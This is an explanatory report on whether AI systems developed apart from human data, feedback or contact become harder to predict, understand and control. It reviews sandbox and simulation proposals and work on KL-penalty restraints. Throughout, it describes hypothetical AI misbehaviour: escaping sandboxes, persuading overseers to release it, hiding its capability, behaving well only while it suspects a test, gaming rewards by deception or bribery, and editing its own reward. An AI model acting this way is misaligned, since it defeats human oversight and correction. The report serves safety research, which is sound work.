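# Developing AI Systems Apart from Human Data and Interaction: Effects on Predictability and Control

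## What it means to develop an AI system apart from people

Most AI systems in wide use learned from people. Developers train the language models behind chatbots on an enormous body of human writing, then adjust them with the help of people who write sample answers or compare the models' replies. A smaller line of research does without some or all of this human input. Its best-known product is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London company DeepMind presented in 2017. It beat DeepMind's earlier champion program without training on any human games. Some researchers now want to build far more general systems in the same way. Others have proposed developing powerful systems in isolation from people as a safety measure.

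Researchers disagree about whether AI systems developed apart from people would be easier or harder to predict, understand and correct. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "apart from people", which covers several different arrangements. It could describe a program that learns a game without human examples and then plays against the public, or a chatbot that learns from much of the internet and then runs on a machine with no network connection.

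### How these systems learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, usually in a game or a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens the method to operant conditioning in psychology and notes that the person training the model establishes the reward. So even a system that is never shown human examples is trained towards a target that a person specified. In Go the target is easy to specify because the rules determine who has won. Nobody has an equally precise rule for whether advice is good, so chatbot developers often base the reward on human judgement.

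Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system trains with or against copies of itself. This gives it a limitless supply of opponents that improve as it does.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict each next piece of a large body of mostly human text, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and much about how people reason and behave. If developers also use reinforcement learning, they usually apply it after pretraining, so it builds on what the model has already learned.

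Developers can combine these methods in different orders. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind explain in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that the original AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned only through reinforcement learning, with no human moves and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

### Four kinds of separation

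Data isolation means training without examples produced by people, such as text, recorded games or demonstrations. Feedback isolation means training in which no person judges or corrects the system's behaviour as it learns. An automatic reward, such as a program that scores the final board in Go or checks a sum against the known answer, meets this condition even though a person designed it.

Contact isolation means running a system in a sandbox, a computing environment from which it cannot reach people, networks or the outside world. Knowledge isolation means keeping facts from a system, for example that humans exist or that its world is a simulation. This is very hard to do when a system is pretrained on human text, because people constantly write about people. It is also the kind of isolation that an operator can lose without noticing, because a capable system might infer a withheld fact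 from other information.

The cases below show how far these separations come apart.

| System | Data isolation | Feedback isolation | Contact isolation | Knowledge isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No: human experts' moves first, then self-play | Yes: the result of the game supplied the reward | No: it played matches against professionals | Not by design, though its only input was the game |
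| AlphaGo Zero | Yes: no human games | Yes: the result of the game again | In training, yes: it played only itself | Not by design, though its only input was the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Only after pretraining: human text first, no human demonstrations afterwards | In the reinforcement learning, yes: automatic checks supplied the reward | No: DeepSeek released it to the public | No: its pretraining text is full of people |
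| A language-model agent in a sandbox without network access | No: human text | Usually no: developers commonly use human ratings | Yes, while the sandbox holds | No: it has read about people, and probably about sandboxes |
| A proposed agent raised in a simulated world that does not know humans exist | Yes, in a strict version | Depends on the design: people could score it from outside | Yes | Yes, while the secret holds |

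AlphaGo Zero and a sandboxed language-model agent are isolated in nearly opposite ways. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games and had little reason to worry about what the program might access. A sandboxed agent has learned from a vast record of human life, and its operator does worry about what it might access. If such an agent finds a hole in its sandbox, that is evidence about sandboxes, not about whether systems trained without human data turn out strange. It is therefore hard to assess claims that "isolation" makes AI safer or more dangerous without knowing what the system is isolated from.

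The separations can also hold for one stage of training and not another. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text. People sometimes describe it as having learned to reason without human help, which is a fair description only of its reinforcement learning.

### Predicting, understanding and correcting

Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do, as distinct from how well it will score. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, illustrates the distinction with chess. A human master can predict with near certainty that a much stronger modern program will beat her, but she cannot predict its next move, because anyone who could reliably do so would play as well as the program. She can only ask which move will lead to a win, and she is as uncertain about the program's move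 as she is about the answer. Remarks such as "it moves its queen a lot" helped observers predict early chess programs, but explanations of this kind lost their value as the programs improved.

People who correctly understand a system's goal can still be wrong about how it will pursue that goal. Go professionals expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo played to maximize its probability of winning, so a half-point win counted as much as a large one. According to Yudkowsky, this is why experts thought the board was balanced in games that Lee was already losing.

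Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". He held that the argument still applied to chess, where machines had been far better than people for years. Confidence about the outcome therefore depends on the program having no weakness that an opponent can find, and on knowing which outcome the system is working towards. In Go, the rules define that outcome. A general system with a vaguer reward has no such rules, so an observer who knows only that it is very capable cannot predict its actions or their results.

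Legibility is how well people can understand a system's concepts, reasoning or messages. It can fail even when people see everything the system does. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 11th-century builder who studies every line of a drawing of an air conditioner but, without knowing the physics, can't see why it would cool a house. People can also follow a solution they would never have guessed, as when a language model writes out its working in ordinary English.

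Controllability is how reliably people can correct, redirect or stop a system. A Go program is highly controllable even when its moves are baffling, because its operator can switch it off and nothing in the game gives it a way to interfere. A system that talks like a colleague could conceivably still resist correction. People often argue that we could not control a system developed in isolation because its thinking would be alien to us, but that conclusion does not follow without further argument.

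### Two intuitions that pull against each other

One intuitive reason to use human data is that it makes a system familiar. A model that has learned from human writing starts with human concepts and a tendency towards human-like behaviour, which some researchers call a human prior. People are practised at guessing what other people mean and will do, and some of that skill should carry over to such a model. A system developed without human data may arrive at solutions, and perhaps concepts, that people have no words for.

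The opposing intuition is that human data also teaches a system about the people who oversee it, including what they like to hear, how they check work, and what they tend to miss. AlphaGo's play hid its lead from the professionals, but Yudkowsky thought this was an accident of the game's structure. AlphaGo probably had no model of humans and played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo. A system that understood its audience could hide its strength on purpose.

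Both intuitions can be right, because they mostly concern different properties. Familiarity helps with predictability and legibility, while a system's knowledge of its overseers bears more on controllability. But starting from human data does not keep a system's behaviour human after enough reinforcement learning. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee had started from human games, yet its 37th move in the second game struck the Korean professional An Young-gil as "rare and intriguing", according to Scientific American's *AI versus AI*.

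### What evidence exists

Much of the literature consists of proposals and arguments about systems that nobody has built. These can expose hidden assumptions, but they cannot show how often the feared or hoped-for outcomes would occur. Controlled experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. Researchers can train one program on human games and another without them, or remove a topic from one language model's training text and leave it in another's. But the systems in these experiments are usually narrow or small. Researchers have also recorded what agents did when no person was giving feedback, and laboratories have reported what happened inside their sandboxes. The sandbox reports cover some of the most capable systems in existence, but those systems were trained on large amounts of human data.

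A highly general system built without human data would be the most direct evidence, but as of early November 2026 no one has publicly shown one. In the nearest recent attempt, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two models from random settings. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A computer runs each program and records the string of bytes it outputs, and the learner is trained to predict the next byte.

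The generator improves by reinforcement learning, so what it learns to produce depends on its reward. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict. They rejected this because random noise is as hard to predict as anything can be but teaches the learner nothing, and a generator could have earned the reward by producing it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means earning the stated reward in a way the designers did not want. They settled on rewarding programs that push the learner further in the direction in which it has recently been learning.

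Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which either model had trained on. Its prediction error fell steadily as the computing power spent on self-play grew, following the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the computing power, E is a floor below which the error does not fall, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. Drawing programs at random from the same language gave much slower progress, so the adaptive choice of exercises was doing real work. Practice on artificial grammars designed by hand beat self-play on text and code, and lost to it on images, music, audio and speech.

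The result shows that models can learn without real-world data, but it is only modest evidence about how general that learning is. The models had fewer than 25 million adjustable parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experiments measured prediction and simple pattern-finding, so they don't show what values or goals a larger system of this kind would have. The separation was also not quite complete, because the researchers chose some training settings by checking performance on web text and DNA, which they acknowledge as limited leakage. The method also cannot supply facts about a particular world, a limit the researchers stressed again when Tel Aviv University publicised the work in November, as reported in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026).

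The most ambitious effort is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that Silver left DeepMind to found. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and, Kahn reports, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The forecasting firm FutureSearch, in *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from the company after its computing cluster came online in June 2026. The firm's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, with a 23% chance of no public result by the end of that year. These forecasts are one firm's guesses about a secretive company, though the absence of published work is easy to check.

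When DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had mastered Go, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that the approach would not work on ill-structured problems such as understanding language, which lack a clear objective. Reinforcement learning has since improved language models a great deal, but those models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had already learned from human text. No one has yet tested at scale whether the approach can solve such problems when it starts from nothing.

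## Proposals for isolated development

People have proposed isolating AI systems for two reasons. Some want to keep a powerful system away from people until they know it is safe. Others, including Silver, expect a system to become more capable if it depends less on what people already know, and treat safety as a further question. Nobody has carried out any of these proposals at the intended scale, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

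### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed how people might keep control of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which then do the same. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, his rules were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people out of a simulation.) Chalmers set out the full argument in a 2010 article, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, and later answered 26 commentaries on it in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

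Chalmers's proposal starts with contact isolation, in which AI systems run in a virtual environment whose laws prevent any action inside it from having an effect outside. He left open whether developers would program the systems, train them or let them evolve, and the systems could then build smarter successors within the simulation. He thought the choice of method would affect their values. Systems that evolved by out-reproducing their rivals would be unlikely to defer to humans, and developers could influence the values of a trained or evolved system only indirectly, by choosing what to reward or select.

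Proponents say isolation would let people inspect a system before it could hurt anyone. Unlike a robot, a simulated system could not attack us or compete with us for space and energy, and observers could study its behaviour and internal processing in many environments. If it seemed benign, they would remove the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication and ending with physical bodies and access to its own code. Otherwise they would leave it in isolation. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation full of conscious systems would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead.

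He then argued that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing a system lets information out and a system that has no effect on us is useless. The people who control the exit are also a weak point, since a system that knew about them could promise to cure diseases or end poverty if they released it. Forbidding conversation wouldn't solve this, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out what its observers hoped to see and behave accordingly.

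Chalmers concluded that developers must also stop information from leaking in, which requires data isolation and knowledge isolation as well as contact isolation. A language model pretrained on the internet does not meet this requirement, even if developers later sandbox it.

He didn't expect even a simulated world to contain a superintelligence. The world's design would contain hints about its designers, and a sufficiently capable system might plan an escape just because designers might exist. He defended the method only for earlier and weaker systems, where it could give people an initial period to observe them.

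Limited computing power would constrain the simulation too, though Chalmers thought this might be a good thing. Simulating a whole physical world, brains included, would take an enormous amount of computation. It would take less to give the world simple physics and run the agents' minds as separate programs, as video games do. Agents that examined their own bodies would then find no brain in them, and would have trouble redesigning their own minds. This would slow any intelligence explosion and give the observers more time.

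Chalmers would have preferred the first systems smarter than humans to come from emulating or enhancing human brains rather than from isolated development, because they would probably keep basic human values, whose flaws we at least understand. On his view, the simulated world is a precaution for minds that did not start out human. It lets people study such minds but does not make them more familiar.

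### Cannell's simulation sandboxes

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a more detailed programme in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). His agents would be born in a simulated world and know no more than an early civilisation did. They would have no internet text, no idea that modern humans exist, and no concept of computing. People would still influence them by writing the world's history and beliefs, and perhaps by guiding the first agents through human-controlled characters. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later versions would resemble Minecraft, and eventually a realistic fantasy world with magic in place of technology.

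The method depends on the agents interacting with each other. At first each agent pursues empowerment, roughly the ability to influence its own future. One formal version maximizes the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, which measures how well the actions predict the observations. Pursuing empowerment teaches an agent skills that are useful for almost any goal, but an agent that never moved beyond it would just accumulate power. An agent living among others also has to predict them, so it builds a model of what they want. The designers then have to connect that model to the agent's own goals, so that it comes to want what is good for the others.

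This is difficult because nobody knows in advance where in the network the model will form. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. A newborn's face detector is little more than a detector for smiley faces, but it responds to real faces often enough to help the brain locate the more sophisticated face-recognition circuits that develop later. He would build similar detectors into his agents, or find the relevant circuits in an early agent and use them to locate the model in later ones.

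Panels of human judges would score how altruistic the agents were. They could also inspect the agents' thoughts, which Cannell expects to include a readable inner monologue. The agents would never receive the scores (feedback isolation), because an agent can't learn to please judges it doesn't know about. In the most demanding test, an agent that has defeated all its rivals must choose between sacrificing its own life to resurrect them and ruling forever at their expense. The testers could then copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

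These tests are meant to evaluate designs rather than individual agents, most of which would never leave the simulation. Once a design had done well over many runs, developers would use it to train a new system in the real world. Cannell expects that system to learn from human language and culture, so only the prototypes would be isolated.

He cites one experiment in support, the 2021 study *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques. He says it showed that an agent can help others in simple environments by increasing their options. He acknowledges that its approximations may not scale, and that its agents lacked the kind of complex learned world model that makes the wiring problem hard. The experiment therefore did not test whether his plan can solve that problem, which is the part most in need of evidence.

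### Objections to the sandboxes

Critics asked how realistic the simulation needed to be. A village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but it wouldn't show how an agent treats outsiders, and an agent in a small, poor world might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. A more realistic world contains more clues about the world outside. Cannell replied that testing alignment (whether an agent acts as others would want it to) needs no more realism than testing intelligence, since both are general enough to carry over between worlds with different physics. He agreed that the tests need enough other agents, and enough variety among them, but said games already produce vast landscapes and crowds of minor characters with little computation.

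The comparison with intelligence is doubtful. Solving a hard puzzle shows that an agent has the ability to solve it, but an agent may behave kindly for many different reasons, and there are fewer ways to tell these apart in a simple world.

Cannell estimates that his method could require as little as one extra training run. If developers need N experimental runs to find a good design, they can do all of them in simulated worlds and then train the final system in the real one, for a total of N + 1. One critic objected that developers couldn't train the agents on the internet without revealing what the simulation is supposed to hide, so they would have to recreate a whole society's experience inside it. Cannell answered that the agents need no data beyond their own lives. He guessed that a human-level agent would need about 20 years of experience, which many copies learning in parallel could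 gain about 100 times faster, in roughly ten weeks.

Cannell's example was VPT, a program that he said had reached expert level at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. But OpenAI trained VPT largely on videos of people playing the game, so it is weak evidence about agents trained without human data. The N + 1 figure also assumes that developers already train agents from scratch in simulated worlds. Cannell was thinking of DeepMind's work on games, and told his critic to forget about language models for the moment. However, today's widely used general systems learn from human text. Their developers would have to give up that text for all their experiments, and if the agents then learned more slowly, they would lose far more than the price of one run.

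Agents might also guess that they are in a simulation. They could notice that their world has too little computing power to have produced them, or find a glitch and exploit it, as players have done in *Super Mario World*. An agent might even behave well indefinitely in case it was being tested. Cannell replies that agents in a low-tech world would lack the concepts to form the idea. He argues that a genius such as Einstein would at best have become a Plato if raised in a village around 400 BCE. He adds that he wouldn't run the early worlds for many generations, and that the simulators could watch for anomalies and rewind time if necessary. He accepts that it could be hard to contain a moderately superhuman agent that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation.

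Cannell's own discussion of religion weakens this reply. An agent that expects gods to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be good, so testers can learn little about its values from its good behaviour. Cannell regards this as a bigger problem than escape, and notes that human societies have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs. He would write religions without moral judgement, or with judgement based on something unrelated to altruism, and he takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism. But people came up with the idea of an unseen judge without any concept of computing, and simulated agents could do the same, correctly concluding that they are being judged.

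Agents trained in simulation would also have to help real people. A critic pointed out that no humans would live in the simulation, and doubted that an agent could learn a simple rule for recognising whom to help, since even a crude animatronic robot can give people a false impression of agency. Cannell replied that agents that learn to help many kinds of creature with many different values should generalize to new ones, and that the final system would then learn what humans in particular want. He compared the remaining risk to that of bringing new humans into the world, which assumes that behaviour in a sandbox predicts behaviour outside it.

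Steven Byrnes, who also works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a related objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Cannell suggests that developers may not need to specify human values in much detail, because a system that empowers people gives them the means to pursue whatever they value. Byrnes replies that people want power mostly to spend it on things like friendship and beauty. A system that maximized their power would favor outcomes in which they never spent it, and might change them so that they no longer wanted to. He imagines it replacing trust between friends with a more efficient system of contracts.

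In replies included in Byrnes's essay, Cannell says that the system should use empowerment only for people's long-term interests and learn their short-term wants directly. Cannell also says it should have a conservative definition of humanity, which would stop it from remaking people. These additions seem sensible, but they require much of the detailed knowledge of human values that empowerment was meant to replace. Agents can't acquire that knowledge in a world without humans, so the final training run would have to supply it, and developers could not use the sandbox to test whether it did.

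Byrnes likes the idea of reading an agent's inner monologue but doesn't expect it to guarantee much. His own monologue is full of made-up terms that mean nothing to anyone else, and the same words can accompany very different thoughts. The judges in Cannell's plan would face a harder version of this problem if the agents had developed their own language and culture.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a narrower idea called STEM AI. Developers would train the system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything outside those subjects.

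One proposal is mainly a form of knowledge isolation that withholds knowledge of people. It need not involve much data isolation, because the system might learn from theorems and protein structures that people produced, even if these reveal little about human psychology. Feedback could come from automatic checks, such as whether a proof is valid. Proponents claim that a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much less able to deceive its overseers. This claim is part of a broader case against giving AI systems models of humans.

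STEM AI could be useful without ever leaving its sandbox, since people could apply its solutions themselves. Hubinger thought its work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major diseases. STEM AI would be little help with any job that requires understanding people, and he doubted it would be good at building the next generation of AI.

Hubinger also saw that ignorance of people would not make the system safe by itself. Even an ideal solver of scientific problems might seek resources or resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. A system that modeled nothing outside its sandbox could also design another system that did. He therefore wanted further checks on what kind of optimization the model was doing, and hoped that the absence of human models would make those checks easier to enforce. The proposal thus depends on people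 being able to examine a model's internal workings well enough to tell what it represents. If their tools miss something, developers may wrongly believe they have achieved knowledge isolation.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is reaching the limits of human data, because imitating people can make a system competent at many things but can't take it beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations.

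Silver and Sutton's proposal in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is a form of partial data isolation. They accept human data as a starting point. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work and then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. The proposal does not include contact isolation, because they also want agents to act in the real world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment.

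Rewards would come from measurable effects. An agent helping someone get fitter might earn reward according to the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would state the general goal, and a separate network would learn which measurements to reward, changing the selection according to whether the user was satisfied. Human feedback would therefore shape the automatic signal that guides the agent from moment to moment. This is the opposite of feedback isolation, and it makes the agent useful in the outside world from the beginning.

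Silver and Sutton name several safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or society changes, and could notice when its behaviour worries people and stop. Developers could correct a badly chosen reward step by step. If an agent told to make paperclips began to consume too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did serious damage. They admit that this cannot guarantee good behaviour. They also expect the physical world to slow AI progress, because even an AI-designed drug must go through time-consuming trials.

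The essay also acknowledges that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, which makes the agents harder to control. It says that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also reduce interpretability, which is close to what this report calls legibility. According to the essay, human language is probably not the most efficient medium for thought, and agents may come to reason in forms that people don't use. The essay describes this as a drawback of greater capability and offers no method for avoiding it.

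The argument about correcting rewards has a gap, because an agent can influence the signs of human concern. If its reward improves when people seem less worried, it can remove the cause of the worry, but it can also hide the cause or falsely reassure people. Either deception would be specification gaming, and an agent with long experience of its users would be well placed to do it. The natural brake also does little to slow research that happens entirely in software.

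Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, seems to be planning a stricter form of data isolation than his essay with Sutton called for, without even the human data that AlphaProof started with. The company has published no research, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the essay's plan for human feedback. If it drops continual correction by users as well as human data, it will lose the main safeguard that Silver and Sutton offered.

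### What each side does with human judgement

Cannell would keep his agents from having contact with people or even knowing that people exist, but he wants the agents to grow up in a society because he thinks they learn to care about others by living with them. Silver and Sutton would use fewer human examples but keep the agent in regular contact with its users.

The two proposals therefore treat human judgement in opposite ways. An agent that learned what the judges thought of it would ruin the test in Cannell's sandbox, whereas Silver and Sutton's agents could not correct their mistakes without learning what their users thought. Cannell's agents get no practice at managing human overseers, but people only begin to correct the final system after the design has left the sandbox. Silver and Sutton's agents would receive correction throughout, and over the same years would learn how the people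 correcting them react.

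## Arguments about whether isolation makes an AI's values harder to understand

Neither Cannell's proposal nor Silver and Sutton's relies mainly on copying people. Whether that makes a system's values harder to understand depends on what copying contributes, which researchers disagree about.

### Human data as a restraint on behaviour

A model that has learned from human text gives very low probability to things people almost never write. Developers who then train it by reinforcement learning often try to keep this human prior by penalizing the model for moving away from it. They measure the move by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then tries to maximize

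E[r(a)] − β·KL(π‖h)

Here π is the system's new policy, which gives a probability to each action a, and h is the human policy. The reward for an action is r(a), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(a)/h(a)) over the actions the new policy takes, so the penalty is larger when the system often takes actions that people rarely take.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This means that r(a) − β·log(π(a)/h(a)) must have the same value for every action, and rearranging gives

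π(a) ∝ h(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. It also shows that maximizing reward without the penalty makes a language model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

Suppose a system can take an ordinary action with a reward of 1 or use an exploit with a reward of 10, and a person would use the exploit one time in a million. With the penalty set at β = 1, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the exploit by e⁹, or about 8,100, so the system uses it 0.8% of the time. If the developers halve the penalty to β = 0.5, the multiplier becomes e¹⁸, or about 66 million, and the system uses the exploit 98.5% of the time. A system developed in data isolation might have started with even odds,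 in which case it would use the exploit 99.99% of the time even at β = 1.

The human prior helps a great deal until optimization outweighs it, and the change is abrupt. In this example, the two actions are equally likely at a β of about 0.65. The exploit can also become the more likely action without any change in β, because a more capable system may find an exploit with a higher reward. If the exploit gives a reward of 20 instead of 10, the system uses it 99.4% of the time at β = 1. The penalty also does not change the reward itself, so a system's good behavior under a strong penalty is weak evidence of how it would behave under a weaker one.

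In practice the penalty restrains a system less than this calculation suggests, because developers have only a model that imitates the human policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain the problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Even if a person would never take a certain action, a finite record of her behaviour can't rule it out, so an imitator trained on that record gives the action a small probability. Training does little to discourage this, because it mainly punishes the imitator for giving too little probability to what she actually did. A new system can then copy the imitator exactly and incur no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

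The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator of a person, which considers every computer program that could explain its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts the person's behaviour well, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will do whatever maximizes the system's reward. Past data fit both programs equally well, and the second is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are easy to describe.

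If it is 20 bits longer than the original, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the original's weight. A system can then wait for the event and maximize reward from then on, with a total KL divergence of no more than about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Using the one-in-a-million exploit every time would produce the same divergence.

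More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one increases extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so they also tested the idea on Mixtral, an ordinary language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to a separate scoring program, but its total KL divergence from the original model was limited over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.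 The agent used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because the original model predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers an apologetic student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it.

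When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and judged the original "more complex/unpredictable" 96% of the time. This complicates the intuition that a system gets harder to predict as its behaviour becomes less human, since the silent teacher was both less human and more regular. But that regularity helped only people who had already seen it, because few would have guessed beforehand that a reward for cheerful replies would produce silence. The experiment is also small, uses a weak agent and a reward whose flaw is easy to see afterwards, and doesn't test the theorem directly.

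Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a penalty based on this imitator restrains a system at least as much as a penalty based on the real person would. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. It also requires a person to answer its requests, so a system in feedback isolation could not use it.

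### Kindness and the reward function

A penalty limits how far a system moves from human behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the system would treat people well. Steven Byrnes, who criticised Cannell's reliance on empowerment, thinks that an agent trained on reward would have no reason to do so unless its designers supplied one. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) begins with the point that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work.

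He thinks there are only two workable explanations. A system can imitate skilled people, which he thinks is how language models get nearly all of their ability, or it can be a consequentialist, meaning it searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it is aiming for. An imitator picks up the restraint of the people it imitates, but a consequentialist uses whatever works. A goal of making the user happy could therefore lead it to drug the user, and a rule against lying could turn into a rule against getting caught.

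In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) counts people as consequentialists whose brains have a reward function with dozens of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He thinks human kindness depends on some of these drives, which make people value friendship and shared norms for their own sake. An agent without them could fully understand kindness but have no motive to practise it.

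In his reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns what Ahmed wants and how queueing gets it. She will join the queue if she wants ice cream too, but nothing she has seen makes her want to do as others do. Most people would feel some pull to follow the norm, particularly if they admired Ahmed. Knowing what someone thinks does not create this pull, since hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking without feeling it.

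A reinforcement learner that watches people gets better at predicting them, but copies them only when it has a reason to. Language models differ because, in pretraining, learning to expect a word in a given context also makes the model more likely to write that word. Observing human conduct therefore directly produces similar conduct.

On this view, the reward function matters more than exposure to people. An agent could work with its users every day for years and learn only how to handle them. Growing up in a simulated society would not be enough either, which is why Cannell needed inborn detectors to connect an agent's model of others to its own goals. Data isolation still matters because it prevents the agent from learning decent behaviour by imitation, but later contact with people would not make up for that loss.

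Silver and Sutton hope to solve the problem by letting human satisfaction adjust the reward. Byrnes points out that an agent whose reward depends on a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker, and that an agent trying to get good results on a Spanish exam could bribe the examiner. Having a second network choose which measurements to reward doesn't help if every one of those measurements is dangerous for a capable agent to maximize.

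Byrnes thinks the designers of such an agent could be wrong about its goals, even though they wrote its reward function and can read it. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned estimate of reward, and that estimate can be mistaken about situations the agent has not yet met. He compares this to a person who never tries an addictive drug because she judges it to be a bad plan, even though her brain would reward her for taking it. Some alcoholics go further and take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We approve of this in people, but if an AI did the same, its designers could no longer tell from the original reward function what it was trying to do.

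The evidence for ruthlessness comes mostly from programs that found unwanted ways to score. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an FAQ by Byrnes, describes a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board and learned to request moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Such cases show that reinforcement learning and search don't themselves add restraint. But the program had no information about the existence of others, so its behaviour cannot show what an agent that understood people would choose to do. Byrnes says that the tic-tac-toe programs are harmless because they have no knowledge of the real world.

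### Objections to Byrnes

Several commenters on the 2026 essay doubted that imitation and consequentialism were the only options. For instance, people also learn from surprises, which doesn't seem to fit either category. Another commenter noted that a planner maximizes its own internal evaluation of a plan, which could depend on learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. If so, calling the planner a consequentialist does not specify what it values. The same commenter admitted that a long search might find plans that scored highly for loyalty without being loyal.

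Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. The question is whether they would build new sciences and industries, as humanity did without outside help. He doubts that current models could. To do it, they would have to keep updating themselves on their own ideas, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound. A reliable test would have to check ideas against some objective, and Byrnes expects that after centuries of this the objective would have replaced almost everything the models had learned from people.

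A critic replied that developers could continue training the models' character throughout, so that the objective never completely determined their behaviour. The critic also argued that people interpret new experience in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes's conclusion seems to depend on an assumption about proportions. Centuries of new material would dilute the original human data, but the effect on conduct learned from that data would depend on what else the models were learning at the same time. Researchers could study this on a small scale by measuring how fast further training on an objective weakens behaviour that a model learned from human text.

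Another commenter argued that evolution made people mostly trustworthy by selecting for those who seemed like trustworthy allies. People are good at reading each other, so someone who only pretended to care about friends would probably be found out and end up with fewer of them. AI developers could apply similar pressure, with the advantage of being able to record everything a system does, examine its internal workings, and test it in invented situations.

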